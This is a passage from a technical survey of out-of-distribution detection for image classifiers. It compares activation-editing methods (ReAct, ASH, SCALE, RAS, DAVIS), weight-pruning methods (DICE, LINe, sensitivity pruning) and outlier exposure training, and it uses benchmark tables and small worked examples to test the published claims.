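| Unfamiliar | 3.6, 0, 0, 0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

Before capping, the two images have the same score. Capping lowers the familiar image's score by 0.5 and the other image's score, which came entirely from one neuron, by 2.8.

For the ImageNet tests, Sun and colleagues set the cap c to 1.0, the 90th percentile of the activations on familiar images. They chose that percentile using images of random noise as stand-in outliers. Across four outlier collections, capping reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4%. The gain was largest on iNaturalist (55.7% to 20.4%) and smallest on textures (53.7% to 47.3%). On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, the average fell only from 35.6% to 32.9%.

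The level of the cap strongly affects detection. FPR95 was 44.6% with a cap at the 99th percentile but 74.6% with one at the 65th, which was worse than using no cap. Capping at the 90th percentile also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, although a deployed system can avoid that loss by classifying with the original activations.

### Removing small activations and scaling the rest

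Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the large activations and removed the small ones. They argued that a modern network's internal representation holds far more than the task needs, so a detector can simplify it drastically. Their method, ASH, finds the p-th percentile of the image's own activations and sets everything below it to zero. It needs no statistics from the training data. The three versions differ in what they do with the activations that remain:

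- ASH-P leaves them alone.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, the sum of the original activations divided by the number that remain.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(Q/Qₚ), where Q is the sum of all the activations before removal and Qₚ is the sum of those that remain.

On the same ResNet-50 and four outlier collections, average FPR95 was 50.3% for ASH-P, 22.7% for ASH-B and 22.8% for ASH-S. The best version of ASH-S discarded 90% of the activations. It accepted only 11.9% of the textures, on which ReAct had done badly, but ReAct remained better on both collections of scenes. On CIFAR-10, with a DenseNet-101 network, ASH-S cut FPR95 from 26.6% to 15.1%.

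*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) introduced SCALE, which drops the removal step and keeps the multiplier:

scaled hᵢ = hᵢ · exp(Q/Qₚ)

Here Qₚ is the sum of the activations above the p-th percentile, and every activation gets the same multiplier. On ImageNet, SCALE's AUROC was 1.73 points higher than ASH-S's on near-OOD images and 0.26 points higher on far-OOD images.

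The four-neuron example shows how the edits differ. ASH and SCALE here treat the two largest activations as the ones above the percentile.

| Edit | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| ReAct, cap of 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| ASH-P | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| ASH-B | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| ASH-S | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| SCALE | 20.0 | 9.8 |

Removing the two smaller activations costs the familiar image 1.5 and the unfamiliar one nothing, so ASH-P ranks them the wrong way round. The ratio Q/Qₚ is 3.6/2.1, or 1.71, for the familiar image and exactly 1 for the unfamiliar one. The multipliers are therefore 5.6 and 2.7. ASH-S gets the order right because its scaling outweighs the harm from its pruning, and SCALE avoids the harm. (The tie under ASH-B comes from the equal weights. In a real classifier, it also matters which neurons remain.)

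### The condition behind SCALE

SCALE's authors made this argument general. They modelled the activations as bell curves with the negative part set to zero, and compared the ratio of mean to standard deviation for familiar and unfamiliar images:

μ(ID)/σ(ID) > μ(OOD)/σ(OOD)

If this holds, then the activations above some percentile make up a smaller share of the total in familiar images than in unfamiliar ones. In the example, the shares are 58% and 100%. Scaling then helps detection and pruning harms it. If the inequality is reversed, so are the effects. If the labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar" in the table above are swapped, for example, ASH-P ranks the pair correctly and ReAct and SCALE rank it incorrectly.

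Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the two ratios on the four main data sets of the OpenOOD benchmark. The inequality was reversed on three of them. They also sorted each image's activations by size and compared the averages at each rank. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, the outliers' largest activations were higher than those of familiar images, as in Sun and colleagues' plot. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they were lower, and the outliers' smallest activations were higher. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 classifiers showed the same pattern as the CIFAR-10 one. All three use a ResNet-18, so Guglielmo and Masana suspect that the pattern depends more on the network than on the data.

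Their AUROC figures, in percent, give each older method its best setting. RAS is their own method.

| Familiar data | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 89.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | 84.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 86.6 |

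The original gains on ImageNet hold up, and on CIFAR-10 every edit by the older methods makes results worse. But the condition is a poor guide to which edit will work. SCALE beats both the plain energy score and ASH-P on three of the four data sets, and the condition fails on three of the four, so it must fail on at least two where SCALE does better.

### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues also found ASH weak on CIFAR-10 in their tests of NAC. ASH's average AUROC on far-OOD images was 78.5%, compared with 90.4% for ReAct. Djurisic and colleagues had reported 96.6% for ASH-S.

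Their DenseNet-101 is a different design from the benchmark's ResNet-18, but that can't be the whole reason. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, reran ASH-S on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and got an average of 96.0% over six outlier collections. Even if it was perfect on three of these, it must have averaged at least 92% on the other three, which were house numbers, textures and scenes. On those three kinds of image, *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives an average of 84% for ASH-S with the benchmark's ResNet-18. The remaining suspects are the percentile setting and the way each group trained its network. (A later section takes up the effects of training.)

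### Matching a reference profile

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) removes the need to choose between pruning and scaling. Guglielmo and Masana sort the activations of each training image and average the values at each rank to get a reference profile. For a new image, they replace the largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second, and so on. Every image ends up with the same set of values, and only their assignment to neurons differs. RAS would give every image in the four-neuron example the same score, so it can distinguish images only if the classifier's weights are unequal.

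RAS has no setting to tune and adds about 6% to the time per image. Guglielmo and Masana report that it beat the older edits in all but one of eight combinations of data set and network, which is true for the false-positive rate but not for AUROC. On AUROC, RAS came first in five combinations. SCALE beat it on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K with ResNets, and ReAct beat it on the EfficientNet-B0 network.

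They also tested the two halves of the method separately. One only lowers activations that exceed the profile, much as ReAct does, and the other only raises those that fall below it. Lowering improved average AUROC by 1.0 to 2.0 points on the four data sets, and raising improved it by 0.1 to 2.2. Excessive activations on unfamiliar images therefore explain only part of the improvement. The full method works mainly by making the scores less variable. On ImageNet-200, the standard deviation of the familiar images' scores fell from 4.6 to 2.0, so average AUROC rose by 2.5 points even though the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar images shrank from 5.5 to 3.6.

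### Networks with negative activations

ASH and SCALE suit networks whose penultimate-layer activations come from a ReLU. These activations are never negative, many are at or near zero, and a small one contributes little to any logit. The sum of the activations is a sensible measure of the total response.

A vision transformer normally applies layer normalisation at that point, which centres each image's activations around zero. A large negative activation with a negative weight is then strong evidence for a class, but ASH removes it because it falls below the percentile. SCALE's ratio also becomes unreliable, because positive and negative values cancel in the sum. If the familiar image in the example had activations of 1.2, 0.9, −0.7 and −0.8, Q would be 0.6 instead of 3.6, and the multiplier would drop from 5.6 to 1.3 even though every activation had the same magnitude as before.

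This affects most modern classifiers, including some that are not transformers. Guglielmo and Masana list ten highly accurate ImageNet networks, and only two have penultimate activations that are never negative.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, give another reason to blame layer normalisation. They argue that it spreads activations evenly, whereas ASH assumes that a few neurons are active and many are idle. They describe ASH as near chance on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but their results table gives an AUROC of 36.8%. That is well below chance and means that ASH usually ranked an outlier above a familiar image.

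The table gives AUROC, in percent, from three groups that tested ImageNet classifiers with negative activations. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network and the other two are transformers. The groups used different outlier collections, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

| Classifier | Tested by | Energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Guglielmo and Masana | 72.4 | 79.1 | 22.7 | 68.6 |
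| ViT-B/16 | Yang, Kim and Bahk | 79.3 | 81.8 | 36.8 | 71.0 |
| Swin-B | Yang, Kim and Bahk | 84.0 | 86.7 | 53.4 | 85.0 |
| Swin-B | Hassan and colleagues | 62.5 | 85.5 | 16.5 | 28.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Guglielmo and Masana | 59.4 | 80.9 | 26.9 | 65.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Hassan and colleagues | 87.3 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 88.1 |

ReAct improves on the energy score in every row. It caps only high activations and leaves negative ones unchanged. ASH does worse than the energy score in every row, though by little more than a point in the last. The two ConvNeXt-B results are hard to reconcile, since even the plain energy score differs by 28 points. The groups probably used differently trained copies of the network, and results from one copy may be a poor guide to results from another.

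### Repairing the ratio and recovering lost detail

The anti-coherence paper, from October 2026, tests the cancellation explanation. Its "absolute fix" computes SCALE's ratio from the absolute values of the activations, which restores the multiplier of 5.6 in the example above. This change alone raised SCALE's average AUROC from 68.3% to 81.6% on ViT-B/16 and from 64.3% to 81.5% on ConvNeXt-B. On another transformer, DeiT3-B, AUROC stayed at 80.5%. Cancellation explains much of the failure on most of these networks.

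The authors then lower the multiplier for images with conflicting evidence. Each neuron either raises or lowers the logit of the predicted class. If the upward contributions add up to C₊ and the downward ones to C₋, both taken as positive numbers, then

anti-coherence = C₋ / (C₊ + C₋)

An image with 6 points of evidence for its class and 2 against has an anti-coherence of 0.25. Outliers tend to have higher anti-coherence, so the method subtracts a multiple of it from the ratio before taking the exponential. With both changes, average AUROC over ten ImageNet networks was 85.8%, against 82.1% for ReAct and 71.3% for SCALE. On a ResNet-50, where the absolute fix changes nothing, the gain over SCALE was only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10 the method scored 91.6%, against 89.6% for the energy score, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than several older detectors.

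*AdaSCALE* (2025) scales activations according to how unfamiliar each image seems. Guglielmo and Masana explain that it estimates this by slightly altering the image and measuring how much the activations change. In their tests, it reached 82.4% on ViT-B/16, but both of its versions did worse than the plain energy score on CIFAR-10.

Hassan and colleagues' own method, DAVIS, addresses a loss of information that occurs one step earlier. In many networks, each penultimate activation is the average of one channel's grid of values. A grid with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as one with four 1s. DAVIS either uses the grid's maximum in place of its average μ, or adds a multiple of its standard deviation σ:

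new hᵢ = μᵢ + γσᵢ

With γ set to 0.5, the first grid gives 1.87 and the second gives 1. Any of the usual scores can then use the new activations. On a ResNet-50, adding DAVIS to SCALE reduced average FPR95 on far-OOD images from 24.8% to 22.8%. The effect was much larger on Swin-B, where Hassan and colleagues combined DAVIS with KNN, the detector that measures distances to training images. FPR95 fell from 69.1% to 37.2% on far-OOD images and from 83.4% to 59.0% on near-OOD ones. These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Hassan and colleagues report the best partner for each network. DAVIS also needs a grid to summarise, and ViT-B/16 has no step that averages one.

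### When an edit improves the ranking

In the four-neuron example, the two images have different activations but the same logit before any edit, and clipping gives them different scores. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) point out in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this effect can also harm detection. A ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 activations, so the activations can change in many ways without affecting any logit. Such changes can still alter which activations are largest, and a detector that clips or prunes will then score two images differently even though the classifier gives them the same logits.

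They separate each image's activations into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that hardly does. They found that the second part helps detect far-OOD images, and that for near-OOD images, edits such as clipping and pruning work better when applied only to the first part.

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in November, ask more generally when a change of representation improves detection. AUROC depends on pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. An edit corrects a pair if it puts a wrongly ordered pair right, and spoils a pair if it does the reverse. Provided that ties are negligible,

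change in AUROC = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled

An edit to the activations can raise the scores of familiar images without improving detection, because it may raise the scores of outliers more. A small edit can change the order of a familiar image and an outlier only if their scores were already nearly equal, so averaging its effect over all pairs of familiar images and outliers can give the wrong answer about whether it helps.

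They also prove that any fixed edit that reverses the score order of even one pair of images will lower AUROC for some choice of familiar and unfamiliar data. In the proof, the image that scored higher before the edit is the only familiar input, and the other is the only outlier.

Wang and Xiao counted corrected and spoiled pairs for an edit of their own, not for ReAct, ASH or SCALE. The edit moved each image's activations towards those of the known classes, which could plausibly make familiar images look more familiar. A version tuned on ImageNet-1K raised AUROC on held-out ImageNet-1K images from 71.8% to 72.9%. With the same settings, it lowered AUROC by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on ImageNet-200, and spoiled pairs outnumbered corrected ones in all nine runs.

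In a separate experiment with a very small edit, Wang and Xiao looked only at the 5% of pairs with the closest scores. The edit's average effect on those pairs correctly predicted whether AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs predicted the wrong direction on all three data sets to which they transferred the edit. AUROC changed by only about 0.2 points at most, on average, for any data set and network. The check also requires some outliers for validation, and using a different kind of outlier could reverse its prediction.

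## Selecting the neurons that matter for each class

Clipping and scaling treat an activation the same way whichever class it supports. But a neuron that is strong evidence for a beagle may be irrelevant to whether an image shows a tractor. Other detectors therefore edit the connections between the penultimate layer and the logits, keeping only those that matter most to each class.

### Removing weak and negative contributions

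*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) measures the connection between a neuron and a class by its contribution, the neuron's activation times its weight for that class. A class's logit is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. Sun and Li plotted every neuron's contribution to the "airplane" logit of a CIFAR-10 classifier. On photographs of airplanes, a small group of neurons supplied most of the logit. On images of house numbers, many other neurons made erratic contributions, which can add up to a misleadingly high logit.

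DICE (short for directed sparsification) averages each contribution over the training set:

DICE contribution of neuron i to class k = wₖᵢ × (average hᵢ over all training images)

DICE ranks the last layer's weights by this number, sets the lowest-ranked ones to zero and computes the energy score from the new logits. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has about two million such weights, one from each of 2,048 neurons to each of 1,000 classes, and DICE set 70% of them to zero. Sun and Li chose that share from six candidates, using images of random noise as stand-in outliers.

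Their explanation is that a logit's variance is the sum of the variances of its contributions, if these vary independently, so removing some contributions makes the logit steadier. This alone does not guarantee better detection, because familiar images lose variance too and the averages for familiar and unfamiliar images may move closer together. On CIFAR-100, the gap between their average top logits instead grew from 6.67 with all the weights to 7.92 with 90% of them removed.

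DICE reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.41% to 34.75% on ImageNet. With DenseNet-101, FPR95 fell from 26.55% to 20.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.45% to 49.72% on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, removing only the lowest-ranked 10% of weights lowered FPR95 to 40.25%, about three-quarters of the full gain. ResNet-50's penultimate activations are never negative, so the lowest contributions come from negative weights, which count as evidence against a class. DICE therefore seems to work mainly by ignoring the strongest evidence against each class. Consistent with this, FPR95 fell only to 52.81% when Sun and Li removed the 70% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, which spares the large negative ones.

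### How LINe builds its score

In *LINe*, Ahn, Park and Kim (2023) first counted the active neurons in the penultimate layer of an ImageNet classifier. Familiar images tended to activate more neurons than textures or species photographs from iNaturalist. The paper's method, Leveraging Important Neurons, is meant to reflect how many of the predicted class's characteristic neurons are active.

The preparation uses the training images:

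1. For each image and each neuron, LINe calculates how much the logit of the image's class would change if the neuron's activation were zero. It ignores the sign of the change.
2. It averages these numbers over the training images of each class, which gives every neuron one contribution per class.
3. For each class, it marks the neurons with the largest contributions. This is the neuron mask.
4. For each class, it multiplies every neuron's contribution to that class by the neuron's weights for all the classes, and marks the largest products. This is the weight mask.

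The classifier then labels a new image as usual, and the predicted class determines which two masks apply. LINe caps the activations at a level δ, as ReAct does, and computes new logits:

new zₖ = bₖ + sum over all neurons i of [mᵢ · Mₖᵢ · wₖᵢ · min(hᵢ, δ)]

Here mᵢ is 1 if the neuron mask includes neuron i and 0 if it doesn't, and Mₖᵢ is defined the same way for the weight mask. The confidence score is the energy score of the new logits.

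Ahn and colleagues use the cap for a different purpose than ReAct does. The cap gives all strongly active neurons the same value, so the score depends less on how active they are and more on how many there are.

### What the Shapley value amounts to

Ahn and colleagues measure a neuron's contribution by its Shapley value, a term from game theory for a player's fair share of a team's winnings. It is the average amount the winnings rise when that player joins, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. Here the players are neurons and the winnings are a logit. With 2,048 neurons there are far too many possible teams to check, so Ahn and colleagues approximate the value by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the logit.

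In the penultimate layer, however, the approximation is exact. The logit is a plain sum, so adding neuron i changes it by wₖᵢhᵢ whichever neurons are already present. The average over all orders is therefore also wₖᵢhᵢ, which is the contribution DICE uses for a single image. The gradient of the logit with respect to hᵢ is wₖᵢ, so the approximation gives the same value.

A result in the LINe supplement fits this algebra. Ahn and colleagues repeated their experiments with a second approximation, integrated gradients, which took almost 11 times as long to prepare. Every reported figure on all three data sets was the same to two decimal places. They conclude that the two approximations give different contributions but the same ranking. If the logit is a plain sum, however, the contributions can differ only in sign.

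What LINe adds to DICE must therefore lie elsewhere. Neither paper sets the two formulas side by side, but the comparison follows from their definitions. When activations are never negative,

LINe contribution of neuron i to class k = |wₖᵢ| × (average hᵢ over training images of class k)

The example below has three neurons and the class "beagle".

| Neuron responds to | Weight for "beagle" | Average activation, all images | Average activation, beagles | DICE contribution | LINe contribution |
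|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Fur | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Long legs | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.90 | 0.54 |

DICE ranks fur above floppy ears because it averages over all classes, and the ear neuron is barely active on most of them. Having more classes lowers that average further. If a neuron is active on only one of 1,000 equally common classes, its overall average is a thousandth of its average on that class. LINe averages within each class, so it ranks floppy ears first.

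Because LINe ignores the sign, it also ranks long legs above fur, even though long legs count against a beagle. The weight mask largely corrects this by multiplying each contribution by the signed weight. The results are 0.50 for floppy ears, 0.20 for fur and −0.49 for long legs, so the mask removes the negative weight first, as DICE does.

LINe also chooses its masks by predicted class, whereas DICE applies one mask to every image. If the classifier labels an image "beagle", LINe checks whether the image has activated the neurons that beagles usually activate. The 2018 pattern monitor likewise compared an image only with training images of its predicted class.

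### Results and the share due to clipping

The table shows FPR95, in percent, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 |
| DICE | 25.63 | 35.15 | 46.49 | 31.72 | 34.75 |
| ReAct | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 |
| DICE with ReAct | 18.64 | 25.45 | 36.86 | 28.07 | 27.25 |
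| LINe | 12.26 | 19.48 | 28.52 | 22.54 | 20.70 |

LINe was best on all four collections. With MobileNetV2, a smaller network, its lead over DICE with ReAct shrank to two percentage points (29.60% against 31.64%), and it did slightly worse on both collections of scenes.

On CIFAR-10, LINe's FPR95 was 14.71%, compared with 20.83% for DICE. On CIFAR-100, it was 35.67%, compared with 49.72%. (One sentence of the LINe paper gives 14.05% for CIFAR-100, which is the difference between the two methods.) Despite its better average on CIFAR-100, LINe did badly on the scenes of Places365, where it accepted 88.50% of the outliers, compared with 79.20% for the plain energy score. Its AUROC there was 63.93%, compared with 77.72% for the energy score. NAC also did badly when CIFAR-100 was paired with Places365.

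Ahn and colleagues tested the parts of LINe separately on ImageNet.

| Clipping | Neuron mask | Weight mask | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 58.41 |
| yes | no | no | 35.40 |
| yes | yes | no | 26.88 |
| yes | no | yes | 23.19 |
| no | yes | yes | 44.88 |
| yes | yes | yes | 20.70 |

Clipping alone accounts for 23 of the 38 points of improvement. Without it, LINe's two masks do worse than DICE's single mask, which reached 34.75%, or 40.25% when it removed only a tenth of the weights, as LINe's weight mask does here. In these figures, LINe's way of choosing connections does better than DICE's only with clipping, where LINe's weight mask reached 23.19% without the other mask and DICE with ReAct reached 27.25%.

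### How far the result depends on the settings

LINe's three main settings are the cap, the share of neurons to remove and the share of weights to remove. Ahn and colleagues published FPR95 for 25 combinations of the two shares on each data set, averaged over the same outlier collections as their main results.

| Familiar data | Best combination (neurons removed, weights removed) | Best FPR95 | Second best | Worst | Main result |
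|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90%, 90% | 14.72 | 14.80 | 15.73 | 14.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10%, 90% | 35.67 | 37.75 | 42.14 | 35.67 |
| ImageNet | 10%, 10% | 20.70 | 24.36 | 33.69 | 20.70 |

The main result on every data set is the best of the 25, except on CIFAR-10, where it differs from the best by 0.01. The cap of 0.8 on ImageNet was also the best of the seven options in a separate comparison. The *LINe* (2023) paper, its supplement and the instructions published with its code do not describe a validation set for choosing these values. The figures are what one would expect if Ahn and colleagues had picked the settings on the test outliers, but they do not prove it. A later section examines this practice.

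The choice hardly matters on CIFAR-10 but matters a good deal on ImageNet, where the best combination is well ahead of the others. Keeping the share of neurons removed at 10% but raising the share of weights from 10% to 30% increases FPR95 from 20.70% to 28.43%. The median of the 25 combinations is 26.75%, roughly the same as DICE with ReAct. Even the worst combination beat DICE on all three data sets. LINe therefore beats DICE as published without careful tuning, but most of its lead over DICE with ReAct on ImageNet depends on tuning.

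Ahn and colleagues attribute the different optimal shares to how overparameterised each network is, meaning how much spare capacity it has for its task. As evidence, they report that 23.39% of neurons rank in the top 10% for more than 30% of the classes in CIFAR-10, compared with 0.58% in CIFAR-100 and 0.15% in ImageNet. But "more than 30% of the classes" means at least four classes in CIFAR-10 and over 300 in ImageNet, so the threshold is far harder to meet for ImageNet whatever the network's capacity. The explanation also gives no rule for setting the shares on a new data set.

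### When the predicted class is wrong

The network always predicts the wrong class for an outlier from a new class, and LINe relies on the outlier failing to activate the predicted class's usual neurons. A misclassified image from a familiar class, however, has often activated many of these neurons, which helps give the wrong class the highest logit. The mask then keeps those activations and may remove the ones that support the correct class.

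Suppose a classifier for apes and bears has an ape neuron with weight 1 for "ape" only, a bear neuron with weight 1 for "bear" only, and a fur neuron with weight 0.5 for each class. The mask for "bear" keeps the bear and fur neurons. For simplicity, the example leaves out clipping and the weight mask.

| Image, labelled "bear" | Ape neuron | Bear neuron | Fur neuron | Logits (bear, ape) | MSP | Energy score | Energy score after the mask |
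|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bear | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 73% | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| An ape | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.5, 1.4 | 52% | 2.14 | 1.81 |

The ape neuron is the only sign that the second image is misclassified, and MSP detects it. The plain energy score ranks the misclassified image above the correctly classified one, because support for a second class raises the total. The mask removes the ape neuron, so the two images get the same score.

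Other misclassified images could get low scores. For example, a blurred image of an ape might be labelled "bear" on weak evidence and activate few of the usual bear neurons. The effect should also be milder on ImageNet, where LINe removes 10% of neurons, than on CIFAR-10, where it removes 90%. Measuring how often each kind of error occurs would require testing LINe on misclassified images, but Ahn and colleagues tested it only on unfamiliar ones.

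### Removing the most influential weights as well

DICE and LINe both keep the connections with the largest contributions. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead prune weights by sensitivity, which is how strongly the energy score responds to a small change in the weight, averaged over the training images. They delete both the weights with sensitivities near zero, which they consider redundant, and the few with the very highest, because they think a network that reacts very sharply to a few weights generalises poorly. They prune neurons in the same way, using the average sensitivity of each neuron's weights.

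Chen and colleagues leave the derivative to software, but it has a simple form. For the weight from neuron i to class k, whose predicted probability is pₖ,

sensitivityₖᵢ = average of pₖ · |hᵢ| over all training images

A well-trained classifier gives class k a probability near 1 on training images of that class and near 0 on the rest. The sensitivity is therefore roughly proportional to the neuron's average activation on images of class k, which is LINe's contribution without the factor |wₖᵢ|. Because the probabilities add up to 1, averaging the sensitivity over the classes gives the neuron's average absolute activation divided by the number of classes. Removing the most sensitive neurons therefore removes those most active on the training data.

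The test used the same ImageNet classifier and outlier collections as DICE and LINe. Pruning only weights gave an average FPR95 of 34.00%, pruning only neurons gave 29.12%, and pruning both gave 25.93%. This last figure was nine points lower than DICE's and five points higher than LINe's. Pruning both narrowly beat LINe on SUN's scenes but accepted 36.17% of textures, compared with LINe's 22.54%. On a vision transformer, pruning only weights gave 24.49%, compared with 32.09% for the energy score, and also pruning neurons did not improve the result.

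The classifier relies on its most sensitive weights. Deleting the top 1% lowered its accuracy from 76.13% to 71.60%, whereas deleting the bottom 40% lowered it only to 75.06%. DICE keeps the strongest connections, while Chen and colleagues delete some of them, yet both rules greatly improve on the energy score with the same network and outliers. The two rules rank connections differently, so we can't tell from these results whether the strongest connections help or harm detection.

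Chen and colleagues chose their four settings using outliers from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, rather than the outliers used for grading. They appear to have used the same 50,000 familiar images for both tuning and grading. They acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee. They found that pruning reduced the average gap between the classifier's probabilities and its actual accuracy by 1.5 points, but they did not test whether pruning helps rank right answers above wrong ones.

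### Later tests of DICE

Several groups have since tested DICE on other networks and outliers and got much weaker results. Guglielmo and Masana compared DICE, at its best setting for each classifier, with the plain energy score. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Familiar data | Classifier | Energy score | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.00 | 82.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.15 | 79.80 |
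| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 87.51 | 87.19 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 83.80 |
| ImageNet-1K | EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76 | 43.32 |
| ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-T | 69.36 | 57.78 |
| ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-B | 59.36 | 58.10 |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 72.35 | 75.53 |

DICE did worse than the energy score on seven of the eight classifiers, though by less than half a point on three of them. Near-OOD images explain part of the drop from the original results. Zhang and colleagues found that DICE did worse than the energy score on near-OOD images for all four of their data sets. On far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, which are closer to Sun and Li's test, DICE did better, with 90.95% against 89.47%.

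On CIFAR-10, DICE does worse than the energy score and MSP on far-OOD images too. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 51.76% for DICE, 41.69% for the energy score and 31.72% for MSP. MSP also beat DICE on a 100-class subset of ImageNet in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024), with an FPR95 of 41.24% compared with 52.20%.

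DICE's average contribution may also be a poor measure of a neuron's importance in networks with negative activations. If a neuron's activation is +1 on half the training images and −1 on the other half, its average contribution is zero, and DICE treats it as unimportant even if its weights are large. This could help explain the losses on EfficientNet and ConvNeXt, although DICE improved results on the vision transformer, which also has negative activations. LINe takes the absolute value of each contribution before averaging, so positive and negative contributions would not cancel out. Guglielmo and Masana's comparison does not include LINe.

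## Training the classifier on outlier images

The detectors described so far all use a classifier trained only on familiar images. An engineer who can retrain the classifier can add images of other things and train it to give low-confidence predictions on them, in the hope that it will do the same for new kinds of unfamiliar image. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named this technique outlier exposure (OE) in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*.

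### The outlier exposure loss

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. For a familiar image, the ordinary loss is −log(p_correct), where p_correct is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. OE adds a term for the outliers:

total loss = average over familiar images of [−log(p_correct)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

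The weight λ sets how much the outlier loss contributes to the training loss, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images. The outlier loss is lowest, at log n, when the classifier gives each of the n classes the same probability.

The table applies both losses to the classifier of beagles, foxhounds and tractors.

| Probabilities (beagle, foxhound, tractor) | Loss if the image is a familiar beagle | Loss if the image is an outlier |
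|---|---|---|
| 99.66%, 0.25%, 0.09% | 0.003 | 4.34 |
| 50.0%, 50.0%, 0.05% | 0.69 | 3.03 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The loss for a confident prediction on an outlier is about four times the loss for an uncertain one. MSP in the second row is half its value in the first, but the loss is still large because "tractor" gets almost no probability. OE therefore trains the classifier to spread probability evenly over all the classes, not just to lower the top probability.

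The outlier loss changes with each logit at the rate pₖ − 1/n. For the first row the rates are 0.66, −0.33 and −0.33, so a training step lowers the beagle logit and raises the other two. On a familiar image of a beagle, a training step on the ordinary loss does the opposite. The network can keep both losses low only by learning features that separate the outliers from the familiar images.

### Gains over the softmax baseline

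Hendrycks and colleagues mostly took trained classifiers and trained them for a few more rounds with the new loss. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures. For Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at low resolution) and Places365 (scenes), the outliers came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. To keep training and test outliers apart, they removed CIFAR images from the first collection and ImageNet-1K images from the second (a later section describes what happens when such sets overlap). They chose λ using distorted copies of familiar images and other artificial outliers, so they did not tune on the test outliers.

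The test outliers included noise, computer-generated blobs, textures, house numbers and scenes. The table gives average AUROC in percent, using MSP as the score both before and after OE.

| Familiar data | Before OE | After OE |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

OE cut the share of familiar images that the CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly flagged from 34.9% to 9.5%, at a threshold that catches 95% of outliers. This measure is the reverse of FPR95 as used here. OE also raised the AUROC of a film-review classifier from 61.6% to 89.3%, with sentences from Wikipedia as outliers.

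Artificial images make up a good part of these averages. The results on related photographs are much less even.

| Familiar data | Test outliers | Before OE | After OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 72.8 | 97.9 |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |

Outlier Exposure (OE) barely improved detection for two of the four pairs. For Places365, the training outliers came from a general image collection, while the test outliers were scenes like the familiar ones. OE gained 25 points for Tiny ImageNet, where both the training and the test outliers came from the larger ImageNet collection.

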